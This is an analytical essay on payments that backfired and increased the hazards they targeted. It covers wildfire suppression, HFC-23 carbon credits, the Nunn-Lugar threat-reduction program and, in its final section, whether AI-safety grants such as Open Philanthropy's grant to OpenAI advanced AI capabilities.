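It is harder to show that suppression has made fires worse than to explain how it could. Dix (2026), in *Study finds fewer — but more destructive — fires in the West*, reports that fires in the West have become fewer but more destructive over 30 years. Suppression would produce that pattern, but hotter, drier weather and more houses near forests could explain much of the destruction. Hanson (2026), in *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution*, says people have assumed, not shown, that a century of suppression made recent fires in the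 sequoia groves unprecedentedly severe. He objects that Congress is considering a bill to allow logging there based on that assumption. A 2025 review, *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity*, found that long-term monitoring of suppression's effects is still rare. Backfire is plausible in dry conifer forests that have gone a century without fire, but nobody has measured B for them, and the measurement would have to include all the homes that firefighters saved in the meantime.

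Higuera-Mendieta and Burke estimated that prescribed burning of 500,000 acres of California conifer forest a year would raise smoke pollution by about 50% in the early years but cut it by about 10% over the decade as a whole. For each acre, the benefit to air quality was about five times the harm from the added smoke, so the offset ratio B is about 0.2. This ratio leaves out burns that escape. About 99% of prescribed burns stay under control, but one that the Forest Service lit in 2022 became the largest fire in New Mexico's history, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why setting forest fires on purpose prevents extreme blazes*.

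California set a goal of 400,000 acres of prescribed fire a year by 2025 and completed 63,551 acres from 2024 to 2025. In April 2026 the US agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, promised to continue a "full suppression strategy", along with more thinning and burning to remove fuel. Suppression and prescribed burning could work together if the burning kept up with the buildup of fuel, but officials have much stronger reasons to put fires out than to light them. The public will blame them within days if a prescribed fire escapes, whereas the fuel left when they put a fire out may not burn until long after they retire.

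## Payments that rewarded making more of the hazard

Some payments increase a danger more directly than levees do. Extra flood losses are a side effect of people building homes behind a levee, but a recipient paid to remove a hazard can earn more by first making more of it. The best-measured case is a United Nations climate program that paid chemical factories to destroy HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that forms as an unwanted by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22.

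Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, most rich countries accepted limits on their emissions. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let them meet part of those limits by paying for cuts in developing countries, which had no limits. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air. Most HCFC-22 plants in rich countries already burned their HFC-23, but those in developing countries released it. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that 19 HFC-23 projects had received 540 million credits by July 2015, about a third of all CDM credits.

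### What a tonne of waste gas was worth

The program's rules treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned one tonne received 11,700 credits. River Resource Hub's campaign article *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce* reports that buyers paid about $140,000 for those credits, 70 times what the burning cost. That implies a cost of about $2,000 and a profit of about $138,000 per tonne. The profit was higher still in 2008, when credits peaked above €24 each, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

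The number of credits depended on two quantities that the factory controlled:

**credits = Q × w × 11,700**

Q is the tonnes of refrigerant the factory makes, and w is the waste rate, the tonnes of HFC-23 formed per tonne of refrigerant. The rate is usually between 1.5% and 4%, and operators can change it by adjusting the process.

If a factory making 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year let its waste rate rise from 1.5% to 3%, it would have 150 extra tonnes of HFC-23 to burn for credits. That would add $20.7 million a year in profit, minus the cost of the wasted raw materials. The credits also rewarded making more refrigerant. At a 3% waste rate, each tonne brought in about $4,100 from credits after the cost of burning, while the refrigerant itself sold for only about €1,600 a tonne in late 2005. China, which had most of the factories, took 65% of the credit revenue in tax. This weakened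 both incentives, but an extra tonne of waste gas was still worth about $47,000 to a Chinese factory.

Making extra gas can harm the climate even if the factory burns all of it, because each credit lets its buyer, such as a European power company, emit one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If the factory would otherwise have released the gas, the added and avoided emissions cancel out and the offset ratio, B, is exactly 1. But if it made the gas only to burn it, the credit just adds emissions. The program aimed to leave total emissions unchanged while making the limits cheaper to meet, so even a few false credits would push B above 1 unless other projects received fewer credits than they had earned.

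### Limits that became targets

In an early warning, Michael Wara, then a research fellow at Stanford, argued in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (2006) that buyers were paying 10 to 100 times what most of the reductions cost and that participants could manufacture credits almost for free. He brought his criticism of the program to a wider audience in *Nature* with *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007).

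The program's executive board already knew about the incentive, and from 2005 its rules limited both Q and w. A factory could join only if it had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. It could earn credits on no more refrigerant than it had made in its highest-output year of that period. The waste rate it could claim was 3% or its lowest yearly rate, whichever was lower.

However, the program announced HFC-23 credits in 2003, before the end of the period used to set the factories' limits. Output at the participating plants rose by about 50% in the last two years of that period, when analysts had expected 33%. Ordinary demand may explain some of this rise. The limit on the waste rate stopped factories from earning more by exceeding it, but it also gave them a strong reason not to go below it.

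CDM Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to change the rules, used 163 monitoring reports and included carbon-market researcher Lambert Schneider's analysis of what the factories did next. Before the program, waste rates had varied a good deal from year to year. Once credits were available, eleven plants ran steadily at or just above the highest waste rate for which they could claim credits.

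Two plants, Quimobásicos in Mexico and Changshu Haike in China, made much less waste gas when they could not earn credits for destroying it. Each had reached its yearly limit on refrigerant early and then went through a whole reporting period in which it could earn no credits. Changshu's waste rate averaged 1.1% from December 2008 to April 2009, with normal output, according to the *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* by the CDM Meth Panel, the program's technical advisers. When credits were available, its rate was above the maximum it could claim under the rules, which was about 1.64%, its lowest rate in 2002–2004. Changshu could therefore have avoided making about a third of the gas it earned credits for.

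Plants also adjusted their output to fit the crediting rules. One Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit, shut down in April 2008, and restarted on May 1, when its new crediting year began. The CDM Meth Panel found that twelve plants stopped production when they reached their limits.

The shutdowns are weaker evidence than the waste rates, because a factory that has to close for maintenance would choose weeks when it can't earn credits, even if it makes refrigerant mainly to sell. The age of the catalyst and how hard the plant is running also affect the waste rate, but they would not explain why it fell at both plants when the credits ran out. Not every factory exploited the rules, since three plants moved above and below their limits with no clear pattern. The journal version of the analysis, *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011),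 concluded that some of the claimed reductions may not have been real.

### Why the board could not simply refuse

Schneider wanted to lower the waste rate that factories could claim. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a reply to Schneider's article, Calel (2011) argued that the problem would remain even if the board knew exactly what each factory would have done without credits.

Calel modelled the problem as a game with two moves. A company first decides whether to start production that is profitable only with credits, and the board then decides whether to grant them. The board would prefer that the company never start. But once the factory is running, the company will release the gas into the air unless it gets credits for burning it, so the board grants them. The company foresees this and builds the factory, and total emissions rise even though everyone has accurate information.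 Calel found that repeating the game didn't help, because the company does best by always producing.

The board did refuse to admit new factories to the program, which prevented the worst version of the problem, in which companies build plants to collect credits. But the refrigerant industry kept growing, and Munnings and colleagues knew of no factory in a developing country that had installed the burning equipment outside the program. The new plants went on releasing their gas. In Calel's model, that harm would make a board give in.

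### The Russian plants

A sister program, Joint Implementation, let countries that had their own Kyoto limits sell credits to each other. In Russia, two chemical plants, one in Perm and one in the Kirov region, earned 54 million credits by burning HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even stronger greenhouse gas. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied the plants in *Nature Climate Change* in 2015, and *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes the results.

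Two of the three Russian projects began with limits like those in the CDM. Both dropped the limits in June 2011, retroactive to January 2010. From the second quarter of 2011, waste gas at both plants jumped to record levels, mostly because of higher waste rates rather than higher output. The third project, for SF6 at Perm, never had such limits. Waste there was 2% of useful output before the credits and reached 16.9% between 2008 and 2010, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

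Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that 28 to 33 million of these credits were excess, or 66% to 79% of those issued for periods without limits. The remaining 21% to 34% represented real reductions, which makes B between about 3 and 5. This is among the clearest cases of backfire in any field, because the increase coincided with the rule change and can be measured against the plants' own earlier records.

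Some of the extra waste gas may never have been produced. The Perm SF6 project won approval in 2011 or 2012 and claimed credits back to 2008, so its managers must either have expected the credits years ahead or adjusted the figures later. Russia's national inventory shows SF6 emissions of 28 to 53 tonnes a year before the projects, yet the projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes a year. Kollmuss said in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that researchers could not prove fraud. The effect on the climate is about the same either way, because a credit allows the same amount of pollution whether the gas was produced unnecessarily or never existed.

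Joint Implementation had a safeguard against this. For every credit it sold, Russia had to cancel one of its own emission allowances, so false credits should have forced it to cut emissions elsewhere. But Russian industry had shrunk so much since 1990 that the country had far more allowances than it needed, and it could cancel some without cutting emissions.

### What the factories would have released anyway

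The defence of the CDM credits is that factories in developing countries would almost certainly have kept releasing HFC-23 without them. Munnings and colleagues also point out that the limits could give a factory too few credits as well as too many. A plant that would have expanded anyway received no credits for the gas it burned above its limit.

They compared the credits of 12 plants in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013 with three guesses about what those plants would otherwise have released. Their figures, in tonnes of HFC-23, give these values of B:

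| Without credits, the plants would have ... | Gas credited | Gas really avoided | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradually installed burners themselves | 41,527 | 33,550 | 1.24 |
| grown modestly until 2008 | 41,527 | 41,542 | 1.00 |
| grown throughout, with no burners | 41,527 | 75,526 | 0.55 |

Munnings and colleagues think the middle row is most likely. The top row is doubtful because no plant outside the program had installed a burner. The bottom row is also doubtful because it takes an industry-wide growth forecast, which includes factories not yet built, and applies it to plants that already existed.

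The middle row is also weak, because it relies on one expert's suggestion about growth at a single plant and makes no allowance for plants becoming cleaner. Changshu cut its waste rate by about a third when it had nothing to gain from waste. If all 12 plants would have been that much cleaner without credits, the estimate of gas actually avoided would fall by a third and B would be about 1.5.

(One correction favours the credits. A 2007 estimate put the warming effect of HFC-23 at 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide. For credits issued at the old figure of 11,700, this lowers every B here by about a fifth.)

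The true value was probably not far from 1, which is much better than the Russian result, but a direct grant could have done far better. Munnings and colleagues put the cost of a burner at about $13.6 million, so equipping all 19 projects would have taken roughly $260 million, plus small running costs. At $12 a credit, the price implied by the campaign article's figures, 540 million credits would cost about $6.5 billion. The overpayment was mostly wasted money rather than added harm, but it gave factories their reason to make more gas. A grant for the burners would have created no credits that let others pollute and no reward for producing extra gas.

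### Lower limits, a ban and a treaty

The board suspended the HFC-23 rules in 2010, after the complaint and an investigation by its technical panel, according to CDM Watch (2011). A later version capped the waste rate that factories could claim at 1%, which is lower than even a well-run plant usually achieves, so a higher waste rate earned no extra credits. Each extra tonne of refrigerant still earned credits up to the output limit, but only a third as many as at 3%.

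The European Union, the main market, went further and barred companies in its emissions-trading system from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013. Munnings and colleagues thought such bans were poorly justified if the only reason for them was that the projects received far too many credits. They also warned that plants might switch off their burners, releasing the equivalent of up to 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That risk is a good reason to replace the credits with something else, but it does little to justify keeping a program that at best roughly broke even.

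The replacement came in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Since January 2020, the amendment has required its members to destroy the HFC-23 from their factories as far as practicable. More than 160 countries have joined, including China and India.

Compliance looks poor. In a 2024 study based on air samples, Ben Adam and colleagues estimated that the world released about 14,000 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, down from a peak of about 17,300 in 2019 but still about five times what countries had reported for 2021. A duty to destroy the gas gives factories no reason to make more of it, but they save money by leaving the burner off, whereas under the credit program they lost money whenever it stopped.

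### Rats and cobras

In 1902 the French government of Hanoi, worried about plague, offered residents a small payment for each rat they killed, with the tail as proof. The historian Michael Vann found in colonial records that officials began to see live rats without tails, because people had cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. Inspectors also discovered people raising rats on the edge of the city, and the government ended the payments. Nobody counted the rats before and after, so it is unclear whether the bounty left Hanoi with more of them.

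A similar story about Delhi is better known but has much weaker support. British officials supposedly paid for dead cobras, residents bred them for the money, and the breeders released their snakes when the payments stopped. The German economist Horst Siebert popularized the story in a 2001 book named after it, but nobody seems to have produced a record from the time showing that it happened.

Paying for measured reductions can work. Kollmuss and colleagues found that one of the six largest project types in Joint Implementation, the destruction of nitrous oxide at nitric-acid plants, had mostly produced real reductions. The credits for destroying this waste gas were probably worth much less than the acid. A bounty is dangerous when making another unit of the hazard costs less than the bounty pays and the payer can't tell new units from old ones. Neither condition is likely when a government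 pays to destroy weapons that inspectors have already counted, as the United States did in the former Soviet Union.

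## Cooperative Threat Reduction, a program that mostly removed its hazard

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried and failed to seize power in Moscow, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had broken up. It left about 30,000 nuclear weapons in four new countries (Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus), according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022). It also left 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons, about 40 biological-weapons institutes, and 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists without full-time work, as GAO told Congress in 2003.

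According to *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, a briefing for Congress (Woolf 2002), Soviet nuclear sites had never kept full accounts of their material and had relied on isolation, guards and the Communist state's control to protect it. The Soviet collapse threatened to raise N in the formula, because more governments now had nuclear weapons on their soil, and p, because unpaid guards and scientists had a reason to sell what they had or knew.

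Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed spending $400 million from the American defence budget on the problem, and the Senate approved the proposal 86 to 8 in November 1991. The money was for destroying the weapons, moving and storing them safely until then, and keeping them from spreading, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). The Defense Department named the program Cooperative Threat Reduction, or CTR, in 1993.

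### How a project worked

The United States first negotiated an "umbrella agreement" with each country on customs, taxes and the legal status of American staff. Russia signed in June 1992, but Kazakhstan did not sign until December 1993. A second agreement for each project, such as destroying a set of missile silos, then specified how much the United States would spend and what each side had to do. The Pentagon notified Congress at least 15 days before committing money, hired American companies, and paid them as the work progressed.

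Recipient governments therefore got very little cash. In 1992 the program mostly bought cranes, cutting tools and vehicles for them, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005). Later it mostly paid contractors to help take the weapons apart. This approach was slow. The program spent less than $30 million in its first year, and after three years it had spent only about a tenth of the $1.2 billion Congress had provided.

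Audits were slow to start too. In 1994 GAO found that the United States had not checked whether recipients were using the aid as intended, and Congress demanded a yearly account. The first account was dated January 5, 1995, but came out on May 31, and its lists of deliveries were outdated and inaccurate, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Regular audits began around then.

Site visits worked well where Americans were paying to cut up missiles, because they could watch the work, but badly where Russia had secrets to protect. GAO reported in 2003 that Russian ministries often denied access to important nuclear and biological sites. The worst case was Mayak, in the Urals, where the program had set aside $330 million to build a storage facility for material from dismantled warheads. After more than ten years of talks, the two governments still had no agreement that would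 let Americans monitor what Russia put in it.

The 1991 law also required the president to certify each year that a recipient was committed to, among other things, obeying arms-control treaties, not replacing the weapons destroyed, and not reusing their nuclear parts in new weapons. In April 2002 the Bush administration found that it could not certify Russia, because of slow progress on chemical and biological weapons. It asked Congress for permission to waive the requirement and got it in July, according to Michael Jasinski of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. A condition probably doesn't influence a recipient much if the donor waives it the first time the recipient fails to meet it.

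### What the program destroyed

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which runs the program, kept a public tally. Its last edition, the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), covers the former Soviet Union and Albania up to May 31, 2013. The last column below, on treaties, is not from the scorecard.

| | Held around 1994 | Removed by 2013 | Share | Did a treaty require destruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
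| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% | No |
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 63% | Mostly not |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 60% | Yes, to meet START I limits |
| Mobile launchers | 442 | 197 | 45% | Yes, to meet START I limits |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 74% | Mostly not |
| Submarine launch tubes | 728 | 492 | 68% | Yes, to meet START I limits |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% | Only their launch tubes |
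| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% | Yes, to meet START I limits |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 100% | No |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes | 194 | 194 | 100% | No |
| Chemical agent (metric tons) | 39,986 | 4,128 | 10% | Yes, all of it |

DTRA's own percentages look better because the agency compares the results with targets for 2018. By that measure, the program had achieved 82% of its goal for warheads and 75% for chemical agent.

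Workers "deactivated" a warhead, rather than destroying it, by taking it off its missile and sending it to a more secure site belonging to Russia's nuclear agency for storage and disassembly, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. Critics complained that the program had not led to the verified dismantling of a single warhead. The Clinton administration answered that the program had never set out to dismantle warheads directly, and Russian officials insisted that they could do this themselves.

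Where a treaty already required the work, the program deserves credit only for getting it done sooner or more safely. START I, the arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. It enforced the limit mainly through launchers and generally let a country keep the missiles it removed from silos and submarines. Russia had begun cutting its START I weapons before much American help arrived, and Clinton administration officials did not dispute that it could probably have finished alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to destroy all their chemical weapons.

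The largest benefit was probably that three of the four countries gave up nuclear weapons. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had promised in 1992 to send their warheads to Russia but then wavered, partly because of the cost of eliminating the missiles and bases. They went ahead after the United States offered to help pay. Little American equipment had arrived by then, so the promise of aid must have mattered more than the aid itself. In June 1995, GAO judged that the program had significantly influenced these decisions, although it had found the aid's material effect limited so far.

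Russian and American pressure also influenced them, as did, in Ukraine's case, written security assurances that Russia later broke. Since the invasion, some Ukrainians have argued that their country should have kept the weapons. If the weapons would have prevented the war, disarming Ukraine made the war possible, and B for that part of the program could be high. But Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years to gain control of the arsenal while Russia and the United States tried to stop it.

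(The scorecard also leaves out some of the program's cheapest successes. In 1994 the United States moved 600 kilograms of enriched uranium from a poorly secured site in Kazakhstan to Tennessee. In 1997 it bought 21 MiG-29 aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons from Moldova, which it feared might sell them to a country that wanted such weapons.)

### Whether the aid paid for new weapons

American opponents objected from the start that if the United States paid to scrap old Soviet weapons, Moscow could spend its own money on new ones. In a 1996 House debate, Representative Gerald Solomon said that "if we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money". The same year, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in a briefing that the program had eased the Russian military's budget problems and freed resources for modernization and the war in Chechnya.

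Aid can free the recipient's own money for other uses, which economists call fungibility. If Russia would have paid to destroy a silo and an American contractor destroys it instead, Russia saves that money without being given any. Nunn replied that the Russians were getting equipment and know-how, not cash, and could not convert it to other uses. His reply addresses the worry that somebody would steal or divert the aid, but not the worry about fungibility.

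The size of the effect depends on what Russia would have done without the program:

**added weapons money = aid × share Russia would have spent anyway × share of freed money going to weapons**

Suppose the aid is $300 million a year, and Russia would otherwise have paid for 30% of the work itself. The aid then frees $90 million a year. If 20% of that goes to new weapons, the program adds $18 million a year to Russian weapons spending.

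The aid also pays for $210 million of dismantling that would not otherwise have happened. If a dollar of new weapons adds as much danger as a dollar of dismantling removes, B is 18 ÷ 210, or about 0.09. But if Russia would have spent a larger share of the money on dismantling anyway, the aid adds more weapons spending and less dismantling. At a share of 90%, it adds $54 million of weapons spending and only $30 million of dismantling, so B is 1.8. The program breaks even at a share of five-sixths, where it adds $50 million of each.

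So the objection is serious only for work that Russia would almost certainly have done itself. That may well be true of the work on the START I launchers. It is much less likely to be true of guarding warheads and nuclear material, which Russian officials considered less urgent than the Americans did. The objection hardly applies to Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had no nuclear forces left to modernize. Of the $2.4 billion spent by January 2002, 57% went to projects in Russia.

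*Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, by the retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin (2015), gives a reason to think the share was fairly high for missiles. Dvorkin rejected the charge, common in Russia, that the Americans had used the program to disarm the country, pointing out that it had destroyed only missiles nearing the end of their extended service lives. Russia would presumably have retired these anyway. But retiring a missile is cheaper than destroying it, and a bankrupt government might have left it in storage with its toxic fuel. Supporters of the program argued that without help Russia would neglect its old weapons in this way and go on modernizing.

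The formula also overstates Russia's saving if "aid" means what the United States paid. Russian critics complained that too much of the money went to American companies and laboratories. Russia could probably have done the same work for less, and it saved only what it would have spent itself.

The Cato Institute's version of the argument has a further problem. The institute complained, correctly, that the program had done "relatively little" so far, but that means the program can't have freed much money either. By the end of December 1994, the month the war in Chechnya began, it had spent about $120 million across all recipient countries.

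Nobody has traced the freed money, and probably nobody could. The limited evidence does not suggest that it paid for a buildup, since around 2000 Russia was deploying about ten or fewer new Topol-M missiles a year while scrapping old ones much faster. The objection became stronger later, when high oil prices made Russia richer. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017, several years after American help with that work ended, although it used a large plant that the United States helped build. A dollar of aid for the same task therefore probably freed more Russian money in 2010 than in 1995.

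### Grants to weapons scientists

The State Department also supported two international science centres, in Moscow and Kyiv, that paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would be less tempted to work for countries such as Iran or North Korea. Congress appropriated $227 million for the centres between 1994 and 2001, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001).

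In 1995 GAO reported that some scientists with these grants might still be working at institutes that designed weapons. Critics took this to mean American money was supporting Russian weapons research. The State Department answered that the grants were meant to supplement the scientists' pay, not to replace their jobs, and that it could be sure nobody was using the money for weapons work.

That answer is only partly convincing, because salaries are fungible too. An institute that can't pay a physicist a living wage may lose him unless a foreign grant makes up the difference. The programs' rules made this kind of support more likely. Managers often restricted grants to institute employees because they had no other way to verify how a scientist spent his time.

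The goals also changed. According to *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, an Arms Control Association analysis of five such programs, the original aim was to create permanent civilian jobs for older weapons experts impoverished by the Soviet collapse. But jobs were hard to create, and scientists "engaged" in research projects were easier to count. So the programs increasingly paid younger experts who expected to stay in the Russian weapons complex and were never likely to leave for Iran. By this account, the programs engaged tens of thousands of people but created at most a few thousand jobs. DTRA's claim to have provided "civilian employment" for more than 22,000 scientists probably refers mostly to temporary grants.

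A similar program at the Energy Department was meant to keep Russian expertise away from Iran. In 2008, however, GAO found that it had funded Russian institutes that were also selling Iran some of that expertise by working on its Bushehr power reactor. Some critics concluded that the United States was funding an Iranian bomb, which the Arms Control Association calls inaccurate.

The benefit of the grants is hard to establish. GAO told Congress in 2000 that "we may never know" how far they reduced scientists' desire to sell their skills. The best attempt to find out is Ball and Gerber's survey of 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). Half of the scientists had received Western grants. About a fifth of the sample said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. The share was 12% among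 grant recipients and 25% among the rest.

(The two groups were the same size, so these figures imply an average of 18.5%, slightly below the 21% that Ball reported in a lecture. Weighting or missing answers might explain the gap, which is too small to affect the comparison.)

A difference of 13 percentage points between two groups of about 300 is very unlikely to be chance, but it could be due to selection. Scientists who apply for Western grants may already like the West more, and reviewers may prefer people who seem trustworthy. Ball and Gerber partly address this in their conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* They found that scientists with Russian grants were no less willing to go than others, so the difference is not simply that successful scientists have less reason to leave. A better test would compare winners of Western grants with rejected applicants, but the sample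 included only about 70 of those.

The survey has two other weaknesses. The State Department's science-centre program paid for it, and the Russian atomic ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so they missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* found that respondents who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go than the others, but that comparison leaves out the ministry's own staff. Willingness to consider a job is also weak evidence that someone would take it.

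If the grants caused the whole difference, and it held for 22,000 recipients, about 2,900 fewer scientists would have been willing to consider such a move. Even if only a few of them would have gone, that matters, because one engineer with stolen centrifuge designs was enough to start Pakistan's enrichment program. The grants may also have helped Russia's own weapons work. One critic told Lincoln Daily News (2011) that the Moscow centre "probably undid" its good work by supporting weapons institutes. But Russia already had thousands of warheads and the people to maintain them, so a few more physicists would have made it only slightly more dangerous. B is probably well below 1 here, although this rests on a survey of intentions and on a judgment about which danger was greater.

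### Laboratories abroad

The biological part of the program most resembles the growth of American high-containment laboratories after 2001. By DTRA's count, the program has helped build or renovate more than 100 laboratory and storage facilities and has organized more than 300 joint research projects on dangerous pathogens. It expanded from seven former Soviet countries in 2008 to more than 30 countries across most of the world by 2017.

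Whether this raised N depends on what was there before. Soviet institutes in Central Asia and the Caucasus already kept collections of plague, anthrax and other germs, often secured by little more than a locked door. Fitting alarms there lowers p, and moving several collections into one secure building lowers N. A new laboratory in a country that had none raises N, though it may also find outbreaks sooner. DTRA's total combines upgrades and new laboratories, and it includes storage rooms. In the former Soviet Union the program probably reduced the danger on balance, because the germs were already there. The case for the program is weaker in countries where it created new capacity, and it depends on somebody paying for filters, power and training after the Americans leave.

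Russia makes the far more serious accusation that the United States and Ukraine used these laboratories to develop biological weapons. In its documented work with Ukraine's government, which began in 2005, the program has upgraded Ukrainian-owned laboratories and paid for safety work and research on dangerous germs. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia seized two of the upgraded laboratories in 2014 and has not let Ukraine back in. Until that year, the program also worked in Russian government laboratories.

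There is no good evidence for the weapons claim. When Russia took it to the UN Security Council in March 2022, the UN's disarmament chief said she knew of no such program. That November the council voted down a Russian proposal for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour. The real danger was that the fighting could release pathogens from Ukraine's laboratories, and in March 2022 the World Health Organization advised Ukraine to destroy the high-threat ones. A collection that is safe in peacetime can become a hazard in a war, even with better locks and training.

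The accusation is itself one of the program's harms. Dual-use work is easy to misrepresent, and a country that believes its neighbour is developing biological weapons may feel justified in developing its own. Because a government that wants a pretext can usually find one, it is hard to say how much of this to blame on the laboratories.

### Failed projects

Between 1993 and 2003 the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million on two projects in Russia that achieved nothing. One was a $95 million plant to destroy liquid rocket fuel. By the time it was ready, Russia had used the fuel in its space launches. The other, a plant to dispose of solid-fuel rocket motors, was designed but never built because the local authorities would not provide the land.

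This money was wasted, but it did not add to the danger, since the fuel was gone and the rocket motors were no more hazardous than before. The loss was about 4% of the more than $5 billion Congress had authorized for the program by 2005.

GAO blamed poor management. The Pentagon office that was supposed to oversee the projects had key posts vacant from 1998 to 2003, and the officials who filled in lacked training in running large projects. After 2003 a manager had to approve each project at three stages before it got more money, and officials met the recipient governments twice a year to check that both sides were doing their part. GAO still faulted the Pentagon for not reviewing finished projects, because without those reviews it was likely to repeat mistakes. GAO also warned that no internal control could remove the risk that a recipient would stop cooperating.

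### After Russia

In October 2012, Russia refused to renew the umbrella agreement. It had money by then and did not want to look like a recipient of aid, so it offered an equal partnership instead. Under a narrower agreement signed in June 2013, Russia and the United States continued to improve nuclear security, while Russia took over the destruction of its missiles, bombers and chemical weapons. Most of the remaining work ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but the two governments kept removing highly enriched uranium from other countries, including Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

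By then Congress had let the program work anywhere in the world. It helped destroy the most dangerous parts of Libya's and Syria's chemical arsenals, and it has equipped border guards and coastal patrols in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. According to DTRA, most of its work is now capacity building, such as training, laboratories and border security, with an occasional project to eliminate weapons. The program received about $350 million a year in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, down from $508 million in 2012. After inflation, the recent amount is less than half of the $400 million Congress first provided for 1992.

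### Why the offset stayed small

The program's best-supported feature is that it paid to destroy existing missiles and launchers that both sides had counted. Under START I, the two countries exchanged lists of these weapons and inspected each other's bases. A new long-range missile costs millions of dollars, and Russia earned no profit when an American contractor cut up an old one. The HFC-23 factories, by contrast, could make more waste gas cheaply and were paid for every tonne they destroyed. Not even the program's harshest critics claimed that Russia built missiles in order to have them scrapped. It is safe to infer that the design of the payments prevented this, although Russia may never have been tempted.

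The program also taught Russia, its main recipient, almost nothing about making weapons. This is an inference too, though a strong one, because Russia already knew as much about building bombs as the United States did. Atoms for Peace, by contrast, gave reactors and training to countries that had neither.

It is less certain that fungibility stayed low because Russia was too poor to do much of the work itself. This explanation seems right for the security of warheads and material in the 1990s but doubtful for the launchers that START I covered. Yearly certification deserves little credit because Congress waived it so easily. Providing goods and contractors instead of cash probably prevented theft, but it could not stop Russia from buying weapons with the money it saved.

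To avoid helping Russia's active nuclear forces, the Pentagon would not pay for better security at sites where warheads waited to be loaded onto missiles, or at transfer points along the way. This restriction kept American money out of Russia's working arsenal, but it left warheads at those sites easier to steal. If theft was the greater danger, as a government task force argued in 2001, the United States should have paid to secure the warheads and accepted a slightly greater risk of helping Russia's forces.

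## How AI-safety money may have advanced AI capabilities

Cooperative Threat Reduction mostly paid contractors to cut up weapons that Russia already knew how to build. AI-safety funders rarely find work so clearly separate from building the technology itself, because much of the expertise is at companies that are also trying to build more powerful AI systems. Safety work is research, testing or policy intended to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Capabilities work makes the systems more capable, whatever its motive, and one project can be both.

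Capabilities work can raise L in the formula, because a more capable system can do more damage. It can also raise N, because more companies learn to build such a system. Finally, it can make the danger arrive sooner, which leaves less time to prepare.

### A grant with a board seat

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains why the foundation, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a young non-profit. OpenAI had approached the foundation about funding safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work.

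The foundation expected more from this partnership than from the money. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, were the two leading organisations trying to build AI that could transform society. If such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only worked on the risks. A funder with a seat on the board could press for safety research and help make concern about AI respectable among leading researchers.

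Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI-safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the foundation's endorsement more than its cash. An endorsement could help OpenAI hire researchers who worried about AI and might otherwise have stayed away. If Hoffman was right, the size of the grant is a poor guide to its effect, as it was with the heavy water for India's reactor.

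(The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. That doesn't make the grant a mistake, but it is a reason to want an outsider's opinion of it.)

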